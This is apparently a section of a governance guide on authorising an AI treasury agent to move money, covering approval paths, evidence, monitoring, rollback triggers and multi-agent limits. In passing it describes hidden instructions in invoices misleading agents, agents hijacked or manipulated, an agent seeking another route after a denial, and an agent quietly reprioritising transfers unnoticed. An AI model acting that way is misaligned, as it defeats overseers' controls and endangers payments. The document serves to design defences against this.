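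Market prices help make trading controls effective because a broker can reject an order priced 20% above the current market. Payments have no similar benchmark to show whether a supplier's new account number is genuine, so checking them requires a list of verified payees or a separate confirmation. The trading rules also don't cover most treasury activity, including payments and ordinary spot currency trades, though they may apply when a bank's agent buys government bonds or trades certain currency derivatives.

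### Which rules affect which stage

This table applies the stages of the example company's ladder to a financial institution. Where a requirement is not binding or does not cover agents, the last column shows where its principles are most useful.

| Requirement | Binding? | Whom it covers | Stage it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | No | US banks, mainly those above $30 billion in assets; excludes agents | Validation before stage 3, fresh analysis before each later stage |
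| OCC framework for examiners | No, but examiners may use it | National banks, federal savings associations and federal branches of foreign banks | Stage 3 onwards, especially once the agent acts alone |
| US Treasury AI risk framework | No | US financial institutions | All, depending on how widely the institution uses AI |
| MAS guidelines, proposed in 2025 | No, but MAS may consider compliance | Financial institutions in Singapore | All, with stronger controls from stage 4 |
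| FSB sound practices, consultation version | No | Financial institutions worldwide | The decision to begin and each increase in scale |
| PRA model risk principles | No, but the PRA expects banks to follow them | UK banks that use their own models to calculate capital | Validation before stage 3 and after major changes |
| UK senior managers' responsibility | Yes | Senior managers of UK banks and many other financial firms | Every decision to widen authority |
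| FCA live testing | Voluntary | Firms that the FCA accepts | Between stages 2 and 4 |
| DORA | Yes | Most financial firms in the EU | Supplier contracts before stage 1, change controls throughout |
| AI Act duties for high-risk systems | Yes, once they take effect | Developers and users of listed systems | None for an ordinary treasury mandate; check again when adding an action |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Yes | US brokers with access to trading venues | Any stage in which the agent's orders reach a venue |
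| EU algorithmic trading rules | Yes | EU investment firms and banks that trade by algorithm | Stage 5 onwards, if the agent trades covered instruments |

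## Getting each step approved

Most of these rules leave the institution to decide who approves each stage. The people who know an agent best usually want it to succeed, so the approvers have to include others who understand it well enough to refuse approval.

### The path through a bank

In the hypothetical bank, the head of treasury starts the process because she will be responsible for the results. She proposes a change to the mandate, explains what the bank would gain, and submits the agent's record. The proposal then passes through up to five reviews:

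1. Technology and security staff find out what the agent can reach. They check that every instruction passes through the runtime check and that staff can cut off the agent's access.
2. Independent validators test whether the agent does the proposed task well enough. They need the exact version that will run, so any security changes have to come first.
3. Operational risk and compliance staff examine staffing, suppliers, fallback procedures and legal duties.
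4. The management risk committee weighs these findings and approves the change, refuses it or adds conditions.
5. The board's risk committee decides if the change would alter the bank's risk appetite.

Internal audit is not on this list because it would later have to audit its own decision. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also keeps testing, risk management and audit separate from the developers. It suggests that boards may prohibit some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical business areas. Funding a bank's payments could be one of those areas, so the head of treasury should ask the board whether it would allow this use before she spends a year on pilots.

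GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, would give oversight of AI to the board's risk committee instead of its technology committee. It would also have the board approve the AI risk appetite, set boundaries on automated decisions, and review material deployments and failures. The board can do this without approving every limit. PCBB (2026), which serves small banks, argues that directors don't need to approve every decision but should be able to explain how the most important ones are made.

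Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which has published part of its governance arrangement, classifies AI as a "material risk type", so its board sets a risk appetite for AI every year, as it does for lending and liquidity. iTnews' *CBA sets up dedicated AI risk committee for governance* reports that a dedicated AI risk committee sits below executive level. Commonwealth Bank's *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025) adds that the board, executives and management committees all help govern AI risk, and that a separate forum supports AI policy and deployment. Because the board sets the risk appetite each year, lower committees can judge individual uses without asking the directors each time.

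Terms of reference, the documents that define a committee's powers, show how such decisions reach the board. Under Bank of Cyprus' *Terms of Reference of the Risk Committee*, the board gives the committee its authority and the committee reports back regularly. The committee can also invite outsiders for specific items, so a bank could have the validator present her own findings and directors wouldn't depend on the treasury's summary. The *Board Risk Committee Terms of Reference* (2026) of Principality, a British building society, makes the committee responsible for overseeing management's response to breaches of risk appetite. A committee with that duty would hear about an agent that paid an unverified payee, even if it had never discussed the agent's limits.

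Banks in Singapore have until October 2027 to do this work. The oversight requirements in the Monetary Authority of Singapore's AI risk guidelines, issued on 7 October 2026, start then, and the controls on each system's life cycle start a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

### The path through a company

A company has fewer specialists, so its approval process is shorter. The treasurer proposes the change, and the chief financial officer (CFO) approves it if the board has delegated enough authority to her. The board's treasury policy sets the outer limits. The example company's policy requires an employee to release every transfer. Stage 3 complies with that policy but stage 4 does not, so the board has to amend it. The same amendment can let the CFO approve later stages up to a set limit, such as €10 million a day in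 transfers between the company's own accounts.

Callway and Grevy recommend written approval from treasury, legal, compliance and IT security before a pilot begins. They also advise asking internal auditors at that point what evidence they will want at the end. Auditors can give an opinion on that evidence later, but the CFO should make the decision.

External auditors don't approve the agent either. They test the company's financial controls, often over a whole year. If the runtime check replaces human release in August, they may have to test one control for the first seven months and another for the rest. Starting a stage at the beginning of the financial year avoids some of that work. The treasurer should also ask the auditors early which records they need, because nobody can recreate missing logs later.

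Each of the company's banks holds a document naming the people who may give instructions on an account, often with limits or a requirement for two signatures. This document is also called a mandate, but it is separate from the agent's. If the agent used the treasurer's login, the company would probably breach the bank's terms and might struggle to recover a loss. A dedicated connection between the company's software and the bank avoids this, though the bank may treat every instruction sent through it as authorised. The company should therefore get each bank's written agreement on whether an agent may send instructions, who bears a loss and how to block the connection at short notice. If one bank refuses, staff can keep handling the accounts there.

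### Which changes need the full path

A committee that has to approve every small change will soon stop reading the proposals. The example company could divide the decisions like this:

| Change | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Replay or shadow running | The treasurer, after a security review of the data the agent can read |
| First real transfers, each released by a person | The CFO, after independent testing |
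| First transfers without prior approval | The full path, including the board if its policy has to change |
| New type of action, or payments to outsiders | The full path, including the board if its policy has to change |
| Higher limit within a range the committee has set | The treasurer and the risk function together |
| New model version for the same task | The risk function after new tests, with a report to the committee |
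| Another of the company's own accounts at an approved bank | The treasurer requests it and the risk function enters it |
| Lower limit or suspension | Anyone on duty, immediately |

The committee should set the delegated range in euros, not as a percentage. If the treasurer and the risk function could raise a limit by 20% whenever they agreed, four increases would take it from €2 million a day to about €4.1 million. An IBM guide to AI governance in banks treats delegated authority and clear routes to the board and senior committees as essential to oversight.

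Some advisers would not let the company reach stage 4. Kyriba's *Automating Treasury Decisions With AI & Human Oversight* says a person must first approve any action that moves money, even one within the agent's scope. Its sample rules require two approvals for transfers of less than $1 million between group companies. But the article also describes a mode in which agents may execute authorised actions within set limits, so its advice is inconsistent. In its response to the FSB, JPMorgan Chase accepts spot checks or periodic review for lower-risk systems.

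JPMorgan's position is more convincing for €60,000 transfers between the company's own accounts, because a person who releases 30 similar transfers a day may add little. Kyriba has the stronger case on currency trades, which it lists among the decisions a named person should always make. A committee that lets the agent trade in stage 5 should record why it disagrees with Kyriba.

### The evidence file

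The committee needs the evidence in one file, which should contain the following:

- The proposed change to the mandate, with the old and new wording side by side. JPMorgan recommends records that can show who authorised an action and how that authority changed over time, so the file should keep every earlier version.
- Results for each type of action, with the number of cases, the model version and the period.
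- Every error, with its cause, its cost and what the company did about it. If nobody knows the cause, the file should say so.
- Tests of the limits, including the forbidden transfers that testers submitted and what the runtime check did with each.
- A rollback drill, in which staff return the agent to its earlier stage and finish the day's work. The file should give the time this took and list any transfers left half-finished.
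- Supplier terms on model changes, outages, access to logs and leaving the supplier. If only the supplier can restore an earlier version, the FSB recommends a contract that guarantees timely information, along with other controls to compensate.
- Staffing, including who handles escalations during holidays and how many each person can review properly.
- Dissenting opinions, in the dissenters' own words. A project manager who summarises an objection may weaken it without meaning to.

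The risk function should take the figures directly from the runtime check's log and the banks' records, because a project team that compiles its own results can leave out awkward cases. According to the FSB, some large banks track approvals and open issues in a central AI inventory, while some banks with fewer AI systems use spreadsheets. A company with one agent could use a folder, as long as nobody can alter old entries unnoticed.

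The committee should also ask for the complete records of some individual transfers, from the balances the agent read to the bank's confirmation. Callway and Grevy suggest a sample of at least five, but the company should check many more. If one record in ten were incomplete, a sample of five would still have a 59% chance of including no incomplete records.

### Judging readiness

A step can't be approved unless the agent has met the exit conditions of its current stage, the runtime check has blocked every forbidden test transfer, the rollback drill has worked, and a named person has accepted responsibility. Good results elsewhere don't make up for failing any of these conditions. A low error rate, for example, doesn't help if staff need to stop the agent and can't.

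Other matters have no pass mark. The committee has to judge whether the pilot resembled the conditions ahead, whether a correction dealt with the cause of an error or only the one case, and whether the benefit justifies the added risk. Members who don't know the technology can still learn a lot by asking for specifics:

| Question | Weak answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| What happened on the worst day? | There were no serious incidents. | One bank's balances arrived at 11.40. The agent escalated nine transfers, and staff completed seven before the deadline. |
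| Who can stop the agent at night? | IT has a procedure for that. | The duty manager can. In last month's drill she did it from home in four minutes. |
| What did the pilot leave out? | It covered all the relevant accounts. | It left out two subsidiaries whose customers pay irregularly, and the mandate excludes them. |
| What did people fix by hand? | Nothing that affected the results. | An engineer repaired 11 balance files, and the results count these as failures. |
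| Who thinks this is a mistake? | Everyone supports it. | The payroll manager does, and her note is in the file. |

The example company's runtime check denies every transfer after 4 p.m., but the company should also determine who can stop the agent at noon if the treasurer is on a plane.

It also helps to ask how many checked items an error rate is based on. Callway and Grevy's guide describes a trial at a $2.8 billion manufacturer, where an agent matched 3,847 of 4,200 bank transactions with the company's records. Reviewers checked a sample of 200 and found two false matches, which the guide reports as an error rate of 0.05%. But two in 200 is 1%, or 20 times as high. The lower figure appears to come from dividing the two errors by all the transactions, most of which nobody had checked. At 1%, about 38 of the 3,847 matches would be wrong. The mistake may be the guide's or the manufacturer's,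 but according to the guide, internal audit found that the trial had met every condition, and the agent went into production.

### How the example company decides

The example company's agent has finished three months in stage 3. The treasurer asks the committee to approve stage 4, and to approve stage 5 in advance so that the agent can move on after 90 days without another meeting. The committee's voting members are the CFO, who chairs it, and the heads of risk, IT security and legal. The treasurer presents the case but has no vote. The minutes, invented for this example, read as follows.

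1. Results. The agent proposed 1,890 transfers. Reviewers overrode 28 of them (1.5%), six because of errors and 22 because they preferred a different amount. They caught 46 of 50 planted errors. A later check of approved transfers found a seventh genuine error. These results meet the exit conditions for stage 3.
2. Causes. Five errors took money from accounts with large payments due in three working days, one day beyond the period that the mandate protects. The other two relied on a calendar that omitted a regional bank holiday.
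3. Stage 4. The committee approves this stage for 90 days, with limits of €250,000 per transfer and €2 million a day. The company can send back a misdirected transfer, and a full day of them would cost about €440 in interest. The low-balance alarm detected every simulated shortfall.
4. Conditions before the start. The board must have amended the treasury policy. The risk function must extend the minimum-balance rule from two working days to three and test it. The alarm must alert a second person if the first doesn't respond within ten minutes, because in the drill it reached only a manager who was on leave.
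5. Exception. The two accounts affected by the faulty calendar stay in stage 3 for another month, using the corrected calendar.
6. Stage 5. The committee refuses approval. The supplier replaced the model after the main period of shadow running, and the new version has decided on only 80 transfers above €250,000. It made no errors, but an agent that made one every three working days could plausibly have the same record. None of the 80 decisions fell near a quarter-end. No bank has yet carried out a large transfer that the agent prepared, so the company doesn't know whether its banks would delay one. The agent has also not begun to recommend currency trades to the dealer.
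7. Evidence for a new request. During stage 4, the agent should decide on at least 600 large transfers in shadow running, including a quarter-end. The treasury manager should also release at least 40 large transfers that the agent has prepared.
8. Objection. The treasurer considers the refusal of stage 5 too cautious, because the alarm already protects payroll. Waiting 90 days will cost up to €3,200 in staff time. The committee accepts this cost because an error on a large transfer could leave wages or taxes unpaid.

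The committee chose to correct the five errors in item 2 by changing the runtime check. Changing the agent would have restarted its count of transfers, and the company would have had to repeat much of stage 3.

Callway and Grevy list four possible outcomes for a pilot: expand it, extend it, rethink the task or supplier, or stop. The committee expanded the pilot for small transfers and extended it for large ones. If it had approved stage 5 in advance, it would have relied on evidence that nobody had collected yet.

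### When one agent checks another

Callway and Grevy apply segregation of duties to agents without exception, and want a person to approve any material action after an agent recommends it and before it is executed. By that standard, a second agent can provide an extra check on what the first one prepares but cannot replace the human approver. Callway and Grevy also treat configuring an agent's task as equivalent to preparing a payment, so whoever configures the task shouldn't be the only person to approve the result.

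The effectiveness of that check depends on what the two agents share. Suppose the first agent makes 20 errors in 10,000 proposals and the second normally catches 90% of errors. If they fail independently, two errors get through. But if eight of the 20 errors come from an outdated balance file that both agents read, the second agent will probably accept all eight. It will also miss about one of the other 12, so about nine get through.

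| What the agents share | What may get past both | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The same misreading, or the same hidden instruction in an invoice | A model from a different developer |
| Supplier | A faulty update that reaches both on the same day | Updating one agent at a time |
| Data source | A wrong or outdated balance | Balances taken directly from the bank for the second agent |
| Administrator | A change that one employee makes to both | Separate people with access to each agent |

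For cash transfers, the most serious weakness may be that both agents use the same data source, because even a perfect model cannot correct a wrong balance if nothing in its data contradicts it. Using different models helps catch other errors but doesn't guarantee independence, since developers train models on much of the same text. The second agent should also reach its own conclusion before reading the first agent's explanation, because a fluent but wrong explanation might lead it to repeat the error. JPMorgan advises against trusting other agents by default and recommends testing how they interact.

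As with human reviewers, the best test of a reviewing agent uses mistakes the first agent has actually made. It may be acceptable for the reviewing agent to miss some mistakes in small transfers between the company's own accounts, which need no prior approval in stage 4 anyway. A payment to a new supplier still needs a person to confirm the account details through a separate channel.

### Fixed approvals and continuous control

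Risk managers disagree about how long an approval stays meaningful once an agent is in use. Supporters of formal approval want named people to approve or reject a written description of the agent, which auditors can later compare with what the agent did. Callway and Grevy want the company to approve this description before anyone configures the software.

JPMorgan points out that some of an agent's behaviour may emerge only when it runs. It says that for riskier agents, controls before deployment may not be enough and firms should consider authorising each action as it happens. IBM's *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions* calls static approvals and periodic reviews insufficient because the risk keeps changing as an agent interacts with data, tools and people.

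Callway and Grevy describe a case that supports both continuous monitoring and careful approval. In late 2025, a European treasury approved an agent for daily cash positioning. It worked faster than staff, and the CFO liked the results. Eight weeks later, internal auditors found that the agent had been classifying some transfers between group companies as low priority, based on past patterns. No control had caught this, and the treasury director learned of it from the auditors. Continuous monitoring might have revealed the problem sooner. But no policy covered whether the agent could set priorities, and careful approvers might have noticed that gap at the start.

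A weakness of continuous control is that nobody ever has to make a decision. If escalations rise by 5% a month, each month looks much like the last, but after a year the total rise is 80%. Someone also has to choose the thresholds, and a team that is tired of alarms may loosen them. IBM sells software for governing AI, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise monitoring, but even its guide keeps the initial approval and periodic reviews.

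A company can combine the two by having the committee approve a range of normal behaviour along with the mandate. Software then compares the agent's daily behaviour with the pilot rather than the previous month, so that gradual changes are easier to detect. The example company might set the upper limit for escalations at twice the pilot's rate. If the agent exceeds it, a person has to go back to releasing every transfer until the risk function has found the cause. Only the people on the approval path can widen the agent's authority, but the software can narrow it without their approval.

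The FSB describes banks that already do part of this. They "certify" an agent for use within defined boundaries and record its status and permitted scope in their inventory. IBM adds that a bank may have to certify the agent again after a material change or incident. An expiry date is still necessary, because an agent can stay within its normal range while the business around it changes. If the example company's committee hasn't renewed its approval after 90 days, the agent loses the authority to act alone, even if monitoring has revealed no problems.

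## Running at full deployment and taking authority back

Full deployment means that an agent has routine authority over a stated set of tasks, while people handle exceptions and check a sample of its work. The example company reaches full deployment at stage 6, when its agent may move up to €10 million a day between the company's own accounts and trade currencies with three banks, but still may not pay suppliers.

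### Powers that stay with people

However well the agent performs, Kyriba would leave several decisions to a named person, including new payees, large payments, loan drawdowns and exceptions to policy. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, sorts actions by risk instead. An agent could on its own make a small payment to an approved data supplier, but would have to escalate a new counterparty, an unusual amount or a change to its own permissions.

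- New payees. Kyriba asks for two approvals and an identity check, since an agent that can add payees can pay anyone.
- Policy exceptions. An agent that can approve exceptions to its own limits has no limits.
- Loan drawdowns. These are too rare to produce much evidence. A company that draws on a facility four times a year would have only 40 cases after ten years, and a clean record would still allow an error rate of 7.5%. Kyriba's sample rules set the agent's drawdown limit at $0.
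- Large releases. Above some amount, a single error would do serious damage even if the agent makes fewer errors than staff do.

The case for having people decide on new payees and policy exceptions depends on who controls the limits, so a better model doesn't weaken it. A company could, however, raise the threshold for large releases as the evidence grows.

### What to monitor

At stage 6, the company loses much of the evidence it had in the pilot, because nobody reviews ordinary transfers beforehand. The override rate now covers only escalated proposals, which are the difficult cases, so the company cannot compare it with the 2% target from stage 3.

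| Measure | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Share of each limit used | The business is growing, or the agent is moving money more often than it needs to |
| Errors, by type and cost | The agent or its data has a fault |
| Escalations | The agent is meeting unfamiliar situations |
| Override rate on escalated proposals | The proposals are worse, or the reviewers are more careful |
| Reconciliation breaks (differences between the company's records and the bank's) | An instruction got lost or went out twice, or money moved without passing the runtime check |
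| Drift (gradual change in amounts, timing or accounts used) | The agent has changed, or the business has |

To find the cause of drift, the company can run the agent every week on the same 50 past days. Because the data is fixed, if the agent's choices change by more than their usual variation, something in the agent has changed. For example, the supplier may have updated the model without notice. If those choices stay the same while live behaviour changes, the cause is more likely to be the business or its data.

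Kyriba recommends checking a sample on a fixed schedule to catch drift. The example company's agent makes about 840 transfers a month. A random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including an error if the agent gets one transfer in 20 wrong, but a little under 50% if it gets one in 100 wrong. So the company also needs software that compares every transfer with the bank's statement each day. That comparison finds lost and repeated transfers, but only a person is likely to notice a pointless transfer that was made correctly.

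Gong also suggests sending a proposal to a person when the agent's confidence is low. Very high confidence in an ambiguous situation would trigger the same review, because an attacker may have manipulated the agent into appearing certain. Gong gives no thresholds or test results, so a company should first check whether its agent's confidence is related to its errors.

### When to roll back or stop

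The thresholds below are examples, and a company should set its own using its pilot results. A rollback from full deployment returns the agent to stage 3, where a person releases each transfer.

| Signal | Warning | Rollback | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | The agent uses over 80% on three days in a week | It proposes more than the limit on three days in a week | A transfer above the limit goes through |
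| Errors | One | Two in a month with the same cause | One that leaves wages or taxes unpaid |
| Escalations | 1.5 times the pilot's rate | Twice the pilot's rate | Balances are missing and the agent does not escalate |
| Overrides of escalated proposals | Over 20% in a month | Over 40% in a month | A rejected transfer goes through |
| Reconciliation breaks | Staff cannot explain one the same day | It is still unexplained the next day | Money reaches an account that is not on the list |
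| Behaviour | Choices change on three of the 50 test days | Choices change on ten | The agent looks for another route after a denial |

Most of the warnings concern rates, which can rise for harmless reasons, while most of the full stops concern single events that should never happen. One transfer above the limit is enough for a full stop, because it means the runtime check has failed and the company can no longer rely on any of its limits.

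Software can apply the rollback and stop triggers automatically, and anyone on duty can suspend the agent on suspicion alone, without asking a committee. An unnecessary stop costs the example company only about €200 in staff time, at five minutes for each of the day's 40 transfers. The company should put in writing that it will not blame anyone for a false alarm, since an employee who fears criticism may wait too long.

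A bank can tolerate fewer false alarms. If its agent funds payments throughout the day, stopping it suddenly could delay settlement, so the bank needs someone ready to take over within minutes.

### A stop, step by step

Suppose at 1.10 p.m. the example company's duty manager sees that a bank has made the same €600,000 transfer to the payroll account twice. She should stop the agent before she tries to find out why.

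1. Revoke credentials. She sets the runtime check to issue no more permissions and to cancel the unused ones. She also asks the banks to block the agent's connection, in case the check itself is faulty. Switching off the AI model would not be enough, because instructions already on their way would still go through.
2. Cancel queued payments. Staff ask the banks, not the agent, for a list of waiting instructions. They hold everything, then release by hand whatever the company still needs, such as a transfer that funds tomorrow's taxes.
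3. Recall sent payments. The extra €600,000 is in the company's own payroll account, so staff send it back. For a mistaken currency trade, a dealer would have to decide whether to make the opposite trade.
4. Reconcile. Staff compare the agent's proposals, the check's permissions and the banks' statements. They find one proposal, one permission and two bank entries. The bank's confirmation had got lost, and the software that connects the company to the bank had sent the instruction again.
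5. Return to manual work. Twelve transfers remain, which take about an hour. Staff enter them on the banks' websites, because the company's own connection caused the duplicate.

Agents can overspend when a reply is lost, a message is repeated, or an action finishes after the software has stopped waiting for it, according to *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026). In Zhu and Wang's design, software sets aside the maximum cost before it sends an instruction, and labels each instruction so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat. Spending stayed within budget in all the failure sequences they evaluated. Staff can apply the same idea during a stop by counting any unconfirmed payment as made until the bank confirms that it was not.

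The longer a stop takes, the more money a hijacked agent can move. Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBank*, design a blockchain bank for AI agents and prove an upper limit on this loss. If a mandate allows an amount L in each period of length w, and an attacker controls the agent for a time t before the owner revokes the mandate, then

loss ≤ L × (t/w, rounded up, + 1)

The loss also cannot exceed the money available in the account. The extra 1 is easy to overlook. Suppose an attacker takes over the example company's agent at 3 p.m. on Monday and the company revokes the agent's authority at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. Those 18 hours fall on two calendar days, so the attacker could have moved €20 million, not €10 million.

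The company can return to manual work only if staff still have the access and knowledge to do it. After a year at stage 6, their bank passwords may have expired, a new analyst may never have funded a payroll, and the person who knew which bank closes early may have left. To prevent this, the company can have staff do the whole job one day a month, including some quarter-ends, while the agent goes back to shadow running. This takes about 40 staff hours a year (€2,400), or about 5% of the time the agent saves on transfers. It also gives the company an up-to-date comparison of the agent's work with that of the staff.

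### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The US broker Knight Capital had no such procedure when its trading software failed on 1 August 2012. In about 45 minutes, the software built up positions on which Knight lost more than $460 million, according to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Over several days, its staff installed new code on the servers that sent orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight, and no second person checked the installation. The missed server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that signalled to this old code that an order was complete, and it never retested the old code. The new code reused a setting that had once switched the old code on.

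When orders for the new programme arrived, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders long after the customers' orders had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in others.

Several controls could have limited the damage:

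- Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- The account where the unwanted positions collected had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it.
- The main risk screen relied on people to watch it, did not display the limits, and ran late when trading was heavy.
- Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff looked for the cause while it kept trading.

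In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that worked, which made things worse because those servers then began to run the old code too.

Without admitting or denying the findings, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, so limits have to work automatically and staff have to disconnect the system before they investigate.

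The comparison with AI agents fails in several ways. A retest could have revealed the fixed fault in Knight's old code, but an agent may pass the same test several times and then fail. Knight's software made about 1,500 trades a second, far more than a treasury agent would, and an agent's errors may instead be slow and plausible. Kyriba observes that a broken rule usually fails visibly, while an agent's wrong answer can look fluent and confident until the accounts don't match. Knight also lost money because it traded at bad prices, which cannot happen with transfers between a company's own accounts. An agent may be harder to stop, though. Once staff disconnected Knight's software, it could not look for another way to trade, but an agent with other tools might find one.

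### When the model changes

Knight's failed repair also shows the difference between narrowing an agent's authority and reinstalling old software. A company can narrow the mandate at any time by changing the limits in the runtime check. Reinstalling an earlier version may bring back old faults, and it is impossible if the supplier has withdrawn that version.

A new model version starts a new record, so it cannot simply take over the old version's authority. The example company could use these rules:

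| Change | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Supplier announces an update three months ahead | Keeps the old version in stage 6 while the new one goes through replay and shadow running, then starts the new one in stage 3 |
| Supplier withdraws the model at short notice | Returns to manual work, puts a replacement through replay, then starts it in stage 3 with a lower daily limit |
| Supplier updates the model without notice | Stops the agent, then treats the new version as a replacement |
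| Developers correct a fault in the agent | Tests it on cases they have not seen, then starts it in stage 3 |
| The fault was outside the agent | Repairs and tests that part, then returns the same agent to its old stage |

The last row applies to the duplicate payroll transfer. The agent proposed it once, so the agent's record still counts, but its authority has to go through the approval path again.

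Three months' notice gives the new version time to make about 2,400 decisions in shadow running, compared with about 840 for one month's notice. Even if all 840 were correct, the upper bound on its error rate would be 0.36%, nearly three times the bound after 2,400 correct decisions. A company that cannot negotiate enough notice could keep a second supplier's model tested and ready, but it would have to pay for two sets of tests.

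### When several agents share a limit

A company that is satisfied with one agent may soon add others, such as one for each subsidiary. Together they may exceed a shared limit even if each stays within it, and *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that checks on each agent's own spending cannot prevent this. The company needs either a central ledger that checks the total or a fixed share of the limit for each agent, though fixed shares can leave capacity unused. If the example company split its €10 million daily limit equally between four agents, each would have €2.5 million, and one that needed €3 million would have to escalate even if the others had spent nothing.

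*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company was willing to risk $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. On average, the company could recover about 75% of a purchase's value. An alert about rising prices then prompted many agents to buy at once.

The agents exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average, even though every order stayed within the individual limits. Ten agents stayed within the company's limit, but 1,000 exceeded it by a factor of 48. An automatic stop that reacted to losses also failed when its information was late. It acted after the agents had committed the money, which left them at 2.2 times the limit.

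In a simulation that assumed all agents reacted to one alert, a central ledger set aside the likely loss before each order. This kept every run within the limit, but the ledger accepted only about 14% of the orders that followed the alert. In a treasury, the rejected transfers might include wages, so a shared limit needs rules for which payments go first as well as a total. Mohammadi warns that losses can still exceed the limit if the ledger underestimates how much each order puts at risk.

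These results come from a model, but agents have also overrun budgets in practice. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 such incidents, although the budgets were for the use of AI models, not for payments.

Agents can also undo one another's transfers. Suppose two subsidiaries each have an agent that must keep at least €1 million in the subsidiary's account, but the accounts hold only €1.8 million between them. The first agent takes €100,000 from the second subsidiary to reach its minimum, and the second agent takes it back. If each transfer is allowed, the money could go back and forth all day. Someone with authority over both accounts has to decide which account may fall below its minimum.

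Gong describes longer chains, in which one agent buys data from another, asks a third to analyse it and pays for execution. He suggests starting inside a single firm, where approved agents buy services from one another with fixed budgets and the payments are only accounting entries. The firm could see whether the agents trade sensibly before any money leaves it.

### When many institutions react alike

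A bank can control its own agents but not those of other banks. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, models how institutions may act alike because they use the same AI models, suppliers and market signals. He measures this with ρ, the average correlation between the actions of each pair of institutions. If N institutions trade amounts that each vary with a standard deviation of s, the standard deviation of their total is

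s × √(N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

For 100 institutions that act independently, this comes to 10s. If ρ is 0.2, it rises to about 46s, even though no institution trades more than before.

Gong's model leads to three propositions. Differences between agents help markets find accurate prices. Agents that respond to the same signals at the same speed make herding and sudden shortages of buyers or sellers more likely. Risk to the whole financial system rises more than proportionally when autonomy and dependence on shared suppliers grow faster than supervision. These are arguments about mechanisms, and Gong has not fitted the model to market data. His empirical work covers share price reactions to AI announcements, not whether agents destabilise markets. The supply of models is already somewhat concentrated. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms that Gong cites, the three largest providers accounted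 for 44% of all the model providers that firms named.

AgentBank shows how such correlation affects how much cash a bank has to hold. Owners deposit a stablecoin, and their agents make payments under mandates that limit amounts and recipients. The bank keeps some of the money in reserve and invests the rest. Xiang and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents belonging to 100 owners. When the agents' needs were independent, the bank had to keep 23% of the idle money that the agents would need in separate wallets. At a correlation of 0.3, it had to keep 48%. The saving was therefore between 52% and 77%, but a company could get part of it without such a bank, because letting each owner's ten agents share one account saved between 23% and 46%. The payments were artificial, so these percentages are a poor guide to what a corporate treasury would save.

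Pooling also exposes every depositor to the same investments. In April 2026, after an attack on the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO, lenders could not withdraw $1.89 billion from one blockchain lending market for four days. Xiang and colleagues replayed that freeze, adding withdrawals equal to 10% of the bank's deposits. With 15% of deposits in reserve, every payment went through, while agents that held the investment directly failed to make 6.5% of their payments by value. In normal times, the bank with that reserve earned about 4.0% a year, compared with the market's average of 4.7%.

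A loss on the investments is more dangerous than a freeze, because it rewards whoever withdraws first. If the bank loses 5% of its assets but keeps paying in full, those who wait share the whole loss:

share recovered = 1 − 0.05 / (1 − share of deposits already withdrawn)

Once half of the deposits have been withdrawn, the remaining depositors recover 90% of their money, and once nine-tenths have been withdrawn, they recover 50%. In the simulation, automated depositors emptied the reserve 27 seconds after the loss became public, while human depositors took 2.6 hours. This difference follows largely from the assumptions that half of the automated depositors react within a minute, half of the human ones react within six hours, and all depositors care only about their expected payout. Under these assumptions, only about a fifth of the automated depositors act within 27 seconds, which is enough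 to empty the reserve.

Managers could not meet and suspend withdrawals that quickly. Xiang and colleagues propose an automatic rule that pays everyone the same reduced share, in this case 95%. If the bank records the loss 30 minutes late, human depositors recover 90.2% even under this rule. An ordinary money market fund would probably empty more slowly, because it usually pays out at set times. But treasury agents watching the same fund could still all place their redemption orders before the same deadline.

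### Is the last stage worth the cost?

Few of the published gains come from agents that move money. Kyriba cites a best-case estimate by the consultancy PwC that agents can save 90% of the time spent on selected finance processes. At Kyriba's customer HelloFresh, a director and two colleagues run the treasury of a business with almost $8 billion in revenue. They use Kyriba's agent to find hard-to-match payments and to answer questions about technical documents, neither of which requires the authority to make a payment.

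The following annual figures for the example company are invented. They assume that staff time costs €60 an hour and that the company earns 3% on cash that would otherwise sit idle. The agent invests €4 million of this cash in stage 4 and €4.5 million in stage 6.

| | Stage 4 | Stage 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time saved | €38,000 | €53,000 |
| Extra interest | €120,000 | €135,000 |
| Software and bank connections | −€50,000 | −€60,000 |
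| Testing new versions, and audit | −€25,000 | −€60,000 |
| Escalations, reviews and practice days | −€12,000 | −€11,000 |
| One bad currency trade | – | −€10,000 |
| Net gain | €71,000 | €47,000 |

Stage 6 brings in €30,000 more but costs €54,000 more, mainly because currency trading needs its own tests with every new model. On these figures, the company should stop at stage 4. It should also compare the agent with a simple rule, such as a nightly sweep. If a sweep could invest €3.5 million of the idle cash, it would earn €105,000 of the interest without an agent, and stage 4 would lose €34,000 a year.

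A group with ten times as many transfers might decide differently, because it would save far more staff time but still test each new model only once. An agent is also worth more to a group that needs to move money at night or at weekends and would otherwise have to pay staff to be available then.

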